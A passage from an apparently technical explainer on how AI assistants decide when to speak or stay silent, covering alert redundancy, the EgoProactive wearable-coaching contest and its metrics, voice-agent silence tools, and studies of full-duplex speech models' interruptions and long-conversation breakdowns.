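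Differences within one year are more informative, because all the systems had the same competitors. In 2017, the redundant share ranged from 10% for one system to 46% for another. Even these figures are noisy, since most of the professional assessors who later checked the 2017 posts thought the volunteers' verdicts were poor.

### Three causes of repetition

A system may repeat itself because it has no record of what it has sent, which can happen when a scheduled assistant starts each check in a fresh session. PROEVENT avoids this by giving the model the current calendar every time.

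Even with a complete record, a system can fail to recognise the same news in different words. "The disk is almost full" and "Server storage is nearly exhausted" have no important words in common, so a filter for identical messages would let both through. Some early alert systems checked for redundancy in a separate step. The system in *ECNU at TREC 2015* (2015) predicted whether a post was relevant, then checked whether it was redundant before sending it.

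Such a filter can also suppress real news. "Your flight is delayed until 6 pm" and "Your flight is delayed until 8 pm" are almost identical, but the second could save someone two hours at the airport. A better test than similarity, suggested by the TREC rule, is whether the new message contains anything substantive that the earlier one didn't. A language model could apply this test to each draft before sending it. Developers would need to measure how many updates it wrongly blocks as well as how many repeats it catches.

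The recipient may also have learned the news elsewhere. The TREC organisers regarded redundancy caused by other systems as a side effect of their test, but someone with several news apps gets repeated alerts every day. A shared calendar partly solves the problem, because an assistant can see that Jerry has already entered the dinner, but it has no such record of news he hears in conversation.

To find out why a message told the recipient nothing new, an operator can check the system's log for an earlier message with the same news. If the earlier message is there but wasn't in the model's input, the model lacked a record of it. If it was in the input, the model failed to recognise the repeat or ignored it. If the log contains no earlier message, the recipient probably heard the news elsewhere, but the operator can confirm this only if the recipient mentions it.

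A "redundant" button like the one at TREC would make this easier to report, though many people might not use it. In 2016, the organisers paid volunteers one Canadian dollar for every 20 alerts they judged. The most responsive volunteer still judged only about 46% of the alerts available to them, and the least responsive judged 0.4%.

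## A wearable coach that decides every eight seconds

Someone following a recipe needs the next instruction within seconds of finishing a step. EgoProactive tests this kind of coaching. It is one of three contests run by the Wearable AI Workshop at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2026. In the organisers' example, someone asks their smart glasses for help making an espresso. The assistant should say nothing while the person grinds the beans, then tell them to put the coffee into the portafilter.

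A camera in the wearer's glasses records the video. After each segment of about eight seconds, the system either interrupts with a short message or outputs a string that means silence. According to the Wearable AI Workshop's *Wearable AI Dataset (ECCV 2026)*, the data also includes the conversation up to each decision point. Umapathi, whose system won the division for larger models, counts 1,947 decision points in the 700 videos the organisers released, with 54.3% labelled as interruptions. The organisers kept the test videos hidden.

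### When a wearer "needs" help

*Plan, Watch, Recover* (Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta made the dataset. Participants wore the glasses and followed written scripts, some with deliberate mistakes. In the dataset, the coach should interrupt if a step has just ended or a mistake has begun. Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted a message, and they had little need for one because they knew the script.

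This can produce odd labels. In one example, the script calls for a person adjusting a skateboard to overtighten a nut by mistake, and the reference message for that moment is an instruction to overtighten it. The contest scores only timing, so a system that interrupted at that moment would get full credit.

The 54.3% is also a poor guide to how often a coach should speak. Kundu and colleagues say they picked about as many silent moments as interruptions, with each silent moment at least five seconds from the nearest interruption. They count 9,935 labelled moments in the 700 videos, which suggests that Umapathi's 1,947 are only a subset. Interruptions make up 5,352 of the 9,935, or about 8 per video. A five-minute recording has 37 segments, so a coach that ran throughout would need to speak at roughly 20% of them.

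### A yes-or-no token in place of a message

Umapathi first trained a model to write either the silence string or a marker followed by the message. The model was far too quiet, so Umapathi trained it to output a single token instead, "yes" to speak or "no" to stay silent. The program doesn't simply take the more likely token. It calculates

p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

and speaks if p is at least a threshold τ. Here z_yes and z_no are the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each token before converting them into probabilities. The formula gives the probability of "yes" relative to "no" and ignores every other token.

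Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 12% and "no" 18%, with the remaining 70% spread over other words. Then p = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.18) = 0.40. The system stays silent if the threshold τ is 0.5 and speaks if τ is 0.35. A developer can change τ without retraining the model.

This provides the probability that Horvitz's rule needs. If a miss is twice as bad as a needless message, the threshold is 1/3, so the system should speak in this example, where the probability is 40%. However, about 54% of the examples the model learned from called for speaking. If only 20% of moments do so in real use, the odds of 0.40 to 0.60 have to be multiplied by (0.20 / 0.80) / (0.54 / 0.46). This lowers the probability to about 12%, so the system should stay silent.

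Other video systems use similar thresholds. In *Proact-VL* (2026), a model for live companions, a threshold of 0.1 produced almost constant speech, 1.0 produced none, and 0.5 worked best. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) stays silent only if the silence token has a probability of at least 0.6. This means it speaks whenever the probability of speaking is above 0.4, which treats a missed message as 1.5 times as bad as a needless one.

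### Four versions of the model

| Version | Due messages sent | Macro-F1 | Geometric mean of the two F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None, because it was always silent | 0.31 | 0 |
| Trained to write the message | 146 of 1,058 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Yes-or-no token, without its past decisions | All, because it always interrupted | 0.35 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no token, with its past decisions | Not reported | 0.70 | 0.70 |

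The model that wrote messages never interrupted needlessly, but it failed to send 86% of the messages that were due. Umapathi attributes this to training on whole messages, which mostly teaches the model how to word a message and does little to teach it whether to speak.

Beginning every reply with the same marker was one possible remedy for the When2Speak models that were too quiet when they learned from full replies. It may not be enough, because Umapathi's first model had such a marker and was still too quiet.

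The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new training target. A model that never speaks needlessly probably has too high a threshold for speaking. Umapathi could also have lowered the first model's threshold by comparing the probabilities of its two markers. If that had brought the score close to 0.70, the yes-or-no token would matter less than the adjustable threshold.

Judging by its scores, the final model was wrong at about 30% of the decision points. Suppose that error rate is the same whether or not a message is due. In a five-minute recording where a message is due at 8 decision points and silence is right at the other 29, the model would send about 6 useful messages and 9 needless ones.

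The winning system also can't generate instructions for the user's next step. Because the contest doesn't score message content, Umapathi left the messages out of the training and had the program fill in a template. A working product would need another model to write the instructions, so the yes-or-no model is best understood as a separate trigger.

### Why useless policies score about a third

Let s be the share of decision points that call for speaking. A policy that always interrupts has a recall of 1 and a precision of s, so its F1 for speaking is 2s / (1 + s). Its F1 for silence is 0 because it is never silent, so its macro-F1 is half its F1 for speaking:

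always interrupts: s / (1 + s) = 0.543 / 1.543 = 0.35

For a policy that is always silent, the share of correct decisions is 1 − s, and the same steps give

always silent: (1 − s) / (2 − s) = 0.457 / 1.457 = 0.31

The macro-F1 of a policy that never speaks approaches 0.5 as messages are needed less often, so the metric is most misleading for assistants that should seldom speak.

The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two F1 scores. If either score is 0, so is the result. Umapathi used this measure to choose between models, although the contest ranked them by macro-F1.

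The geometric mean can also mislead. A coin toss at every decision point would score about 0.50, higher than the 0.40 of the model that wrote messages. The coin would send about 529 useful messages and 445 needless ones, while the model sent 146 useful messages and no needless ones. The model also made fewer errors in total, 912 against about 974. A score of 0.50 therefore means very little, and the final model's 0.70 is less impressive than it looks beside the zeros in the table.

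When Kundu and colleagues prompted commercial models without training them, the models did no better than a coin flip. Over six datasets, including EgoProactive, the average geometric mean was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.48 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.07 for GPT-5.2, which interrupted almost constantly. The paper's appendix lists some of these scores under different models, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the individual results. Letting each model rewrite its own prompt did not close the gap with the trained systems.

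### What past decisions add

The final model receives the last four turns of the conversation, including its own decisions. Umapathi argues that without this history the model has no record of whether it has already helped, so it interrupts every time. This makes sense, since two segments of someone grinding coffee look much the same.

But the model might also have interrupted every time because it had learned almost nothing from the video. In the training data, 54.3% of examples called for speaking. A model that had learned only this rate would set p to 0.543 at every point and, with τ at 0.5, always interrupt. Trying higher thresholds would show whether the model without a history could distinguish at all between moments to speak and moments to stay silent.

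If instructions tend to come at regular intervals, the history could also help a model by letting it keep time from its past decisions, even if it hardly uses the video. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) shows that policies that ignore the video can score well on similar benchmarks. On Ego-MC-Bench, a program that never saw the video raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declared the step complete at 30 seconds. Its F1 for detecting mistakes was 0.373, compared with 0.27 for the best published result, though it confirmed no steps in time. On another benchmark, GuideMe, a policy of never speaking matched or beat 11 of 13 published results.

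The geometric mean wouldn't detect a policy that speaks on a timer, because such a policy both speaks and stays silent. To find out how much Umapathi's model relies on the video, someone could replace the frames with black images and keep the conversation history.

Chen reduced the problem by training a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, each taken the same length of time after a step began. The right answer was to speak at one moment and stay silent at the other, so the model couldn't use elapsed time to tell them apart. In tests on such pairs, the model ranked a finished step above an unfinished one 90–92% of the time, compared with 66% before training.

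A model's history can also make it too quiet. *DirCast* (2026) describes a live esports commentary system that became more likely to stay silent once its context contained a few seconds of silence. To correct this, the system lowers its threshold for speaking whenever it has recently spoken less than human commentators do. This suits a commentator, who is supposed to keep talking. But a coach may be quiet because the wearer is kneading dough for ten minutes, and a falling threshold would eventually produce a pointless remark.

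Written plans had a similar effect in Kundu and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 4.6 interrupted at 72% of the scripted deviations when it had no plan, but at only 28% when given a model-written list of steps. The researchers suspect that when a plan names the current step, the model treats that step as still in progress.

### Instructions that set the interruption rate

Umapathi needed more training data than the organisers had released, so he built an automatic labeller. One language model sends questions to another that takes the video as input, then marks the moments when a coach should speak. He developed the labeller's instructions on six videos with official labels and checked them on six others.

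Early versions of the labeller often marked a moment slightly too late. If the mark fell into the next segment, it counted as two errors, a miss in one segment and a needless interruption in the next. Allowing a one-second difference raised the geometric mean by about 0.05.

The labeller also repeated itself while people were drawing, rolling or wiping. In one video it marked 20 interruptions for a task with about five steps. Umapathi therefore told the labeller to give one instruction for a repeated motion and then stay silent, and to mark at most one interruption per segment.

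The same models and tools produced very different labels under two sets of instructions. One set led to interruptions in 53% of the segments, or a message to the wearer every 15 seconds, and the other in 11%, or a message every 73 seconds.

Umapathi points out that the labeller reached 53%, close to the official 54.3%, without being given that figure. He takes this as a sign that the instructions captured where a coach would speak. However, he had revised the instructions by comparing the labeller's output with the official labels. The match shows that the labeller followed the contest's idea of coaching, which doesn't mean people want advice every 15 seconds.

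A cheaper labeller used only written narrations of the videos. It covered four times as many videos at a tenth of the cost per video, but a model trained only on its labels scored 0.49 on the released videos, which is about chance. The narrations contained details that the model couldn't see in its few frames, so it had to learn to guess.

### Why a larger model didn't help

Larger models did not always score higher. With the same training method, models with 2, 4 and 27 billion parameters had geometric means of 0.691, 0.701 and 0.699, respectively. In the contest's large division, the two best entries had about 4.5 billion parameters each and beat entries with 27 billion and 28.9 billion.

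Perhaps Umapathi's tests didn't require the larger models' extra ability. Each model saw at most 32 small frames, however long the video had been running, and the labels rewarded following a script. Size may matter more when a model works without training. In Chen's tests of untrained models on Ego-MC-Bench, only the large Qwen3.8-Max did better than the policies that never saw the video.

Unfamiliar recordings remained a bigger problem than model size. On 140 videos from HoloAssist, a dataset of instructors guiding people through tasks, Umapathi's winning model had a geometric mean of only 0.59.

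### Without token probabilities or training

Many users of commercial models can't see token probabilities or train the model. They can still ask for a yes or no, but they can't move the threshold. They could ask the same question several times and count the answers, but this is slow and imprecise. Getting ten answers would take ten calls every eight seconds, and if the true probability of "yes" is 0.40, the share of "yes" among them would still have a standard error of about 0.15.

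Access to the probabilities may not be enough without training. Umapathi reports that the untrained model was always silent, but not how it would have done with a lower threshold. Chen measured 66% for an untrained model, which suggests that a threshold alone would bring a modest improvement.

Anyone who writes a prompt can include the assistant's recent messages and explain how to treat repeated actions. Umapathi tested this message history only in a trained model, so its effect on a prompted one is uncertain. Anyone with some labelled recordings can also compare the assistant with a coin toss and a timer, without access to the model's internals.

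Changing the prompt's wording can partly replace the threshold τ, since it raised the labeller's interruption rate from 11% to 53% without any training. But a developer can raise τ in small steps, while the effect of a new sentence in a prompt is hard to predict. The operator therefore has to run the new prompt on recorded examples and count both kinds of error again.

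## Voice assistants that must know when not to answer

The wearable coach decided every eight seconds whether to speak. On a phone call, people usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, so an agent has much less time to decide, and the caller notices a mistake at once.

Retell AI uses a prompt to handle the common case of a caller who says "hold on", perhaps to look for a bank card. The developer instructs the model to reply with exactly NO_RESPONSE_NEEDED when this happens, and the agent then says nothing and keeps listening.

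### Silent options on other platforms

Some platforms use a tool call instead of a phrase to keep the model silent. ElevenLabs' *Skip turn* describes a tool for when the user says something like "Give me a second". OpenAI recommends a similar tool, `wait_for_user`, for its gpt-realtime-2 model because voice agents tend to respond by default. The tool does nothing except give the model an alternative to remarks such as "I'm here" or "Take your time". OpenAI intends it for hold music, television and side conversations. If someone is clearly talking to the agent but the words are unintelligible, the agent should ask them to repeat the request.

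A badly chosen token for silence can cause stranger faults on a call than in a chat. In *Unnecessary responses from Vapi*, Neall describes telling a model to answer "-" whenever it should stay quiet. The model did this at the right moments, but Vapi's platform misinterpreted the hyphen and sometimes sent random keypad tones into the call.

Pipecat's *Filter Incomplete User Turns* describes a voice-agent framework in which the model begins every reply with a marker. A tick means the user has finished, so the agent speaks the reply. According to Pipecat, the other two markers suppress the reply for 5 or 10 seconds, after which the model tries to re-engage the user. Using a marker for spoken replies as well as for silence is the remedy suggested earlier for the When2Speak models that learned from full replies.

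Google and Microsoft give the developer's prompt a smaller role. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes a "proactive audio" setting that lets Gemini decide not to respond to irrelevant content. The developer can turn it on but gets no threshold to adjust. Microsoft's *Use Hold and resume* describes a hold feature based on word lists and a timer. This should make it more predictable, but it could miss an unusually worded request to wait. None of these guides gives an error rate.

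### Why a mistaken silence costs more on a call

In the busy group chat, only 4 of 200 messages needed an answer from the assistant, but on a call between one person and an agent, nearly every turn needs one. If the agent wrongly stays silent on 1% of turns, about 18% of 20-turn calls will contain at least one unexplained gap (1 − 0.99^20).

A caller who gets no answer has to keep listening and can't tell whether the agent is working, didn't hear, or has lost the connection, while someone in a text chat can do something else and check later. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, gives the example of an agent that asks whether the user likes toast. The user says "No", hears nothing, and has to say it again.

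The user and the agent can also end up waiting for each other. After skipping a turn, the ElevenLabs agent stays quiet until the user speaks or another turn-taking rule applies. If the agent mistook an answer for a request to wait, the user may be waiting too. In a group chat, the next message from anyone would give the model another chance to respond.

A timer can end this deadlock. OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* describe one that calls the model after a set period without speech, partly in case the speech detector missed something. The sample setting is six seconds, which would be reasonable after an ordinary question but would irritate someone fetching a card from another room. Microsoft lets developers set both the delay and the number of reminders before the hold ends.

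Some speech that seems needless is useful on a call. "I'll check that order now" gives the caller little new information, but it shows that the agent heard the request.

### A choice every 80 milliseconds

Most of these systems first have to determine whether the user has finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that OpenAI's earlier systems used a small detector for this, which cut people off when it triggered too early and made the agent seem slow when it triggered too late. OpenAI's GPT-Live has no such detector in its audio path because its voice model is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time.

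A full-duplex model has to keep choosing whether to speak, rather than output NO_REPLY once and stop. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) studies several of these models, including Moshi and PersonaPlex. These two produce a text token for every 80 milliseconds of sound, either part of a word or a filler that stands for silence. That makes 750 choices a minute, compared with 48 a day for the half-hourly heartbeat. With only a 0.1% chance of starting to speak at each step, a model would have a 53% chance of speaking within a minute (1 − 0.999^750).

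Developers can still instruct some of these models on when to speak. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* suggests rules such as responding only to a supported topic, or interrupting only when it would materially help, for example by preventing a major misunderstanding. But it warns that instructions don't precisely control when the model stops speaking, so where silence is essential, the application itself has to control playback.

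OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-learning company Speak saw almost 80% fewer interruptions of learners than with earlier turn-based systems. This is promising for a tutor, but OpenAI doesn't say how often the model failed to speak when a learner needed help.

### Questions, falsehoods and dangers

Peng and colleagues tested whether full-duplex models speak up when the content calls for it. They wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics and changed one utterance in each. This utterance could be a neutral remark, a direct question to the model, a false claim attributed to an authority, or a mention of an imminent dangerous action, among other cues. The speaker then kept talking. The researchers shortened every gap between words to at most 0.12 seconds to remove the usual opportunities to speak.

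The models had no rule about interrupting in the main test, so it measures behaviour learned in training. The table shows how often a model began an utterance of at least four words within four seconds of the cue.

| Cue | Moshi | PersonaPlex | PersonaPlex with extra training | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral remark | 7% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 42% |
| Direct question | 15% | 34% | 21% | 1% | 35% |
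| False fact | 8% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 41% |
| Hazard | 10% | 16% | 4% | 0% | 42% |
| Neutral remark, then 1.5 seconds of silence | 12% | 83% | 56% | 98% | 68% |

False facts made almost no difference to how often the models spoke, and hazards made little difference. If a model should stay silent after neutral remarks, PersonaPlex wrongly interrupted after 10% of them and failed to intervene for 84% of hazards. Raon-SpeechChat's high rates of speaking don't show better judgement, because it talked almost continuously whatever the speaker said.

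PersonaPlex's rise from 10% to 16% after hazards may be a small real effect, but it amounts to about 12 extra responses in 200 trials and could be chance. The pattern is also less clear for Moshi, whose rate rose by only 5 points after a pause, slightly less than PersonaPlex's 6-point rise after a hazard.

PersonaPlex's extra training was reinforcement learning aimed at pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. It nearly eliminated the model's responses to neutral remarks but also reduced its responses to hazards from 16% to 4%. A score based only on needless interruptions would show a clear improvement.

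Peng and colleagues don't report how often human listeners would have interrupted. Many people let a false claim pass until the speaker finishes, so an assistant's silence after one isn't always a mistake. Silence is much harder to defend when someone is about to do something dangerous.

### Looking for a suppressed response

A model might have become more inclined to speak without quite starting. To check this, Peng and colleagues calculated the probability of producing part of a word at each step:

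P(word) = 1 − P(padding) − P(end of padding)

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of the filler tokens between words. Averaged over the two seconds after the cue, a direct question raised P(word) by 0.13 in Moshi and 0.07 in PersonaPlex, compared with a neutral remark. A pause raised it by 0.06 in Moshi and 0.30 in PersonaPlex, and false facts lowered it by 0.03 and 0.02, respectively.

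So the test showed no sign of a suppressed correction. Umapathi's method of adjusting the threshold would probably not help, since a lower threshold would make the models respond to neutral remarks at least as readily as to false ones. The test didn't cover hazards, so the models may still have a suppressed tendency to warn about them.

Another test gave the models more opportunity to speak by leaving 1.5 seconds of silence after each cue. Moshi responded to 21% of false facts and 21% of hazards, against 12% of neutral remarks. This was the only setting in which the content of a cue clearly affected whether a model spoke. PersonaPlex spoke after about 80% of each type. With natural pauses throughout, neither model's rate for false facts or hazards differed from its neutral rate by more than 4 percentage points.

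Giving the model permission to interrupt had even less effect. In some recordings, the speaker began by asking it to interrupt straight away if they said something wrong or mentioned doing something unsafe. Response rates for the relevant cue stayed within 3 points of the neutral rate. This part of the study is the closest to a prompted policy, but the user spoke the request, and PersonaPlex's written instruction still said only that it enjoyed a good conversation. A written rule about warnings might work better.

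Finally, Peng and colleagues left ten seconds of silence after the cue so that the models could reply without interrupting. PersonaPlex responded to every hazard, but a judge model found a warning or a safer alternative in only 7% of its replies, and in 4% of Moshi's. When the two models replied to a false claim, they challenged it about 15% of the time, though most of their answers to direct questions were relevant.

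A separate trigger that detected danger and prompted these models to speak would therefore usually produce an unhelpful remark. Not all voice agents fail this way. Jarvis, the meeting assistant described earlier, responded to most uncorrected false claims, though it had a document to check them against.

### Turns that belong to someone else

MP-Bench tests for the opposite mistake, answering when it is another person's turn. In its spoken game, three simulated people and the agent form two teams, each with a leader and a follower. When one team's leader says a word or number, the other team's follower has to respond. The agent should speak on half of the test turns and stay silent on the rest.

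All ten real-time voice agents scored between 46% and 53%, about the same as a degenerate policy. Under a second score, every correct silence counts, but speech counts only if the answer also follows the game's rules. This helps show which agents spoke too readily.

PersonaPlex got 4.7% on this second score. Even if all of that came from correct silences, it stayed quiet on at most 9% of the turns when it should have, so its false interruption rate was at least 91%. The same calculation gives minimums of 60% for Gemini 2.5 Live and 44% for GPT-Realtime. Freeze-Omni was probably too quiet instead. In another part of the benchmark, it responded only 18% of the time when someone directly asked for its view.

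Shih and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is recognising who is speaking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost perfectly on a transcript with speaker labels, but only 49% when the labels were removed. GPT-Realtime and Gemini 2.5 Live did better with only one human player, scoring 76% and 68%. Even then, Gemini 2.5 Live's published precision and recall imply that it spoke on about half of the turns when it should have been silent.

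But trouble recognizing speakers may not fully explain the wrong turn decisions. Given the audio, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 78% of the questions whose answer was a speaker's name, but it made only 53% of the game's turn decisions correctly.

The real-time agents' prompt included the instruction "Respond naturally to whatever the user says or asks" and didn't mention silence, which may have contributed to the errors. With an added warning that there might be several speakers, the five agents tested stayed at 47% to 52%. MP-Bench therefore mostly measures the agents' trained habits under a prompt that favours speaking, not how well they would do with an instruction to wait and a tool for doing so. Shih and colleagues didn't test GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 3.8 Live.

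### When silence is a breakdown

A full-duplex model can also fall silent because it has stopped working properly. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played 40 recorded conversations to five models for up to an hour. In one run, PersonaPlex began normally, was repeating a phrase after 6 minutes, was silent at 9 to 10 minutes, and was producing gibberish by 13 minutes.

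Kim and colleagues counted a silence as prolonged if the model said fewer than three words in each of two consecutive minutes. This happened in all of Moshi's runs and 85% of PersonaPlex's, and both models eventually produced gibberish in every run. These runs used a recorded speaker who couldn't react to the model, so two quiet minutes could sometimes be appropriate. But prolonged silence also occurred in 70% to 87.5% of live sessions, in which another AI system talked with the model.

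The timing is better evidence of a breakdown. Moshi and PersonaPlex keep stored calculations for only the latest four minutes of conversation. When the researchers changed the length of this window, the silences began after about 1.6 window lengths and the gibberish after about 2.7. If the silences were a response to the conversation, they would have little reason to start later in a model with a longer memory.

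The likely cause is that the model loses its first stored entry. Moshi's public fine-tuning code starts each training example with an empty memory, so the first entry is always available during training. In a long call, the window eventually discards it. Keeping that entry prevented gibberish in every test, while keeping any other single early entry failed in at least one run. In Moshi, keeping the first entry also raised the share of runs without prolonged silence from 0% to 67.5%.

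A second fix discourages recently used words, to stop repetition, and gradually makes silence less likely when both sides have been quiet for a long time. With both fixes, prolonged silence fell to 7.5% of Moshi's runs and 47.5% of PersonaPlex's. Of the 19 PersonaPlex runs that still fell silent, 18 resumed within another minute. The second fix could be a nuisance after a user says "hold on", because it would push the model to speak when it had been asked to wait.

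These failures involve trained models and how they store a conversation, so better instructions about silence wouldn't fix them. They also don't explain the missing warnings in Peng and colleagues' tests, because those recordings typically lasted about 50 seconds, well within the four-minute window.

According to Uberti and Malkani, GPT-Live handles long calls by preparing a second copy of the model with a shortened history while the first continues the conversation, then switching to it. OpenAI hasn't published how often GPT-Live still falls silent by mistake.

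When an agent is suspiciously silent, an operator could ask it a simple question. If the agent was only waiting, it should answer sensibly. If it stays silent or produces gibberish, the operator should restart the session before changing the prompt.
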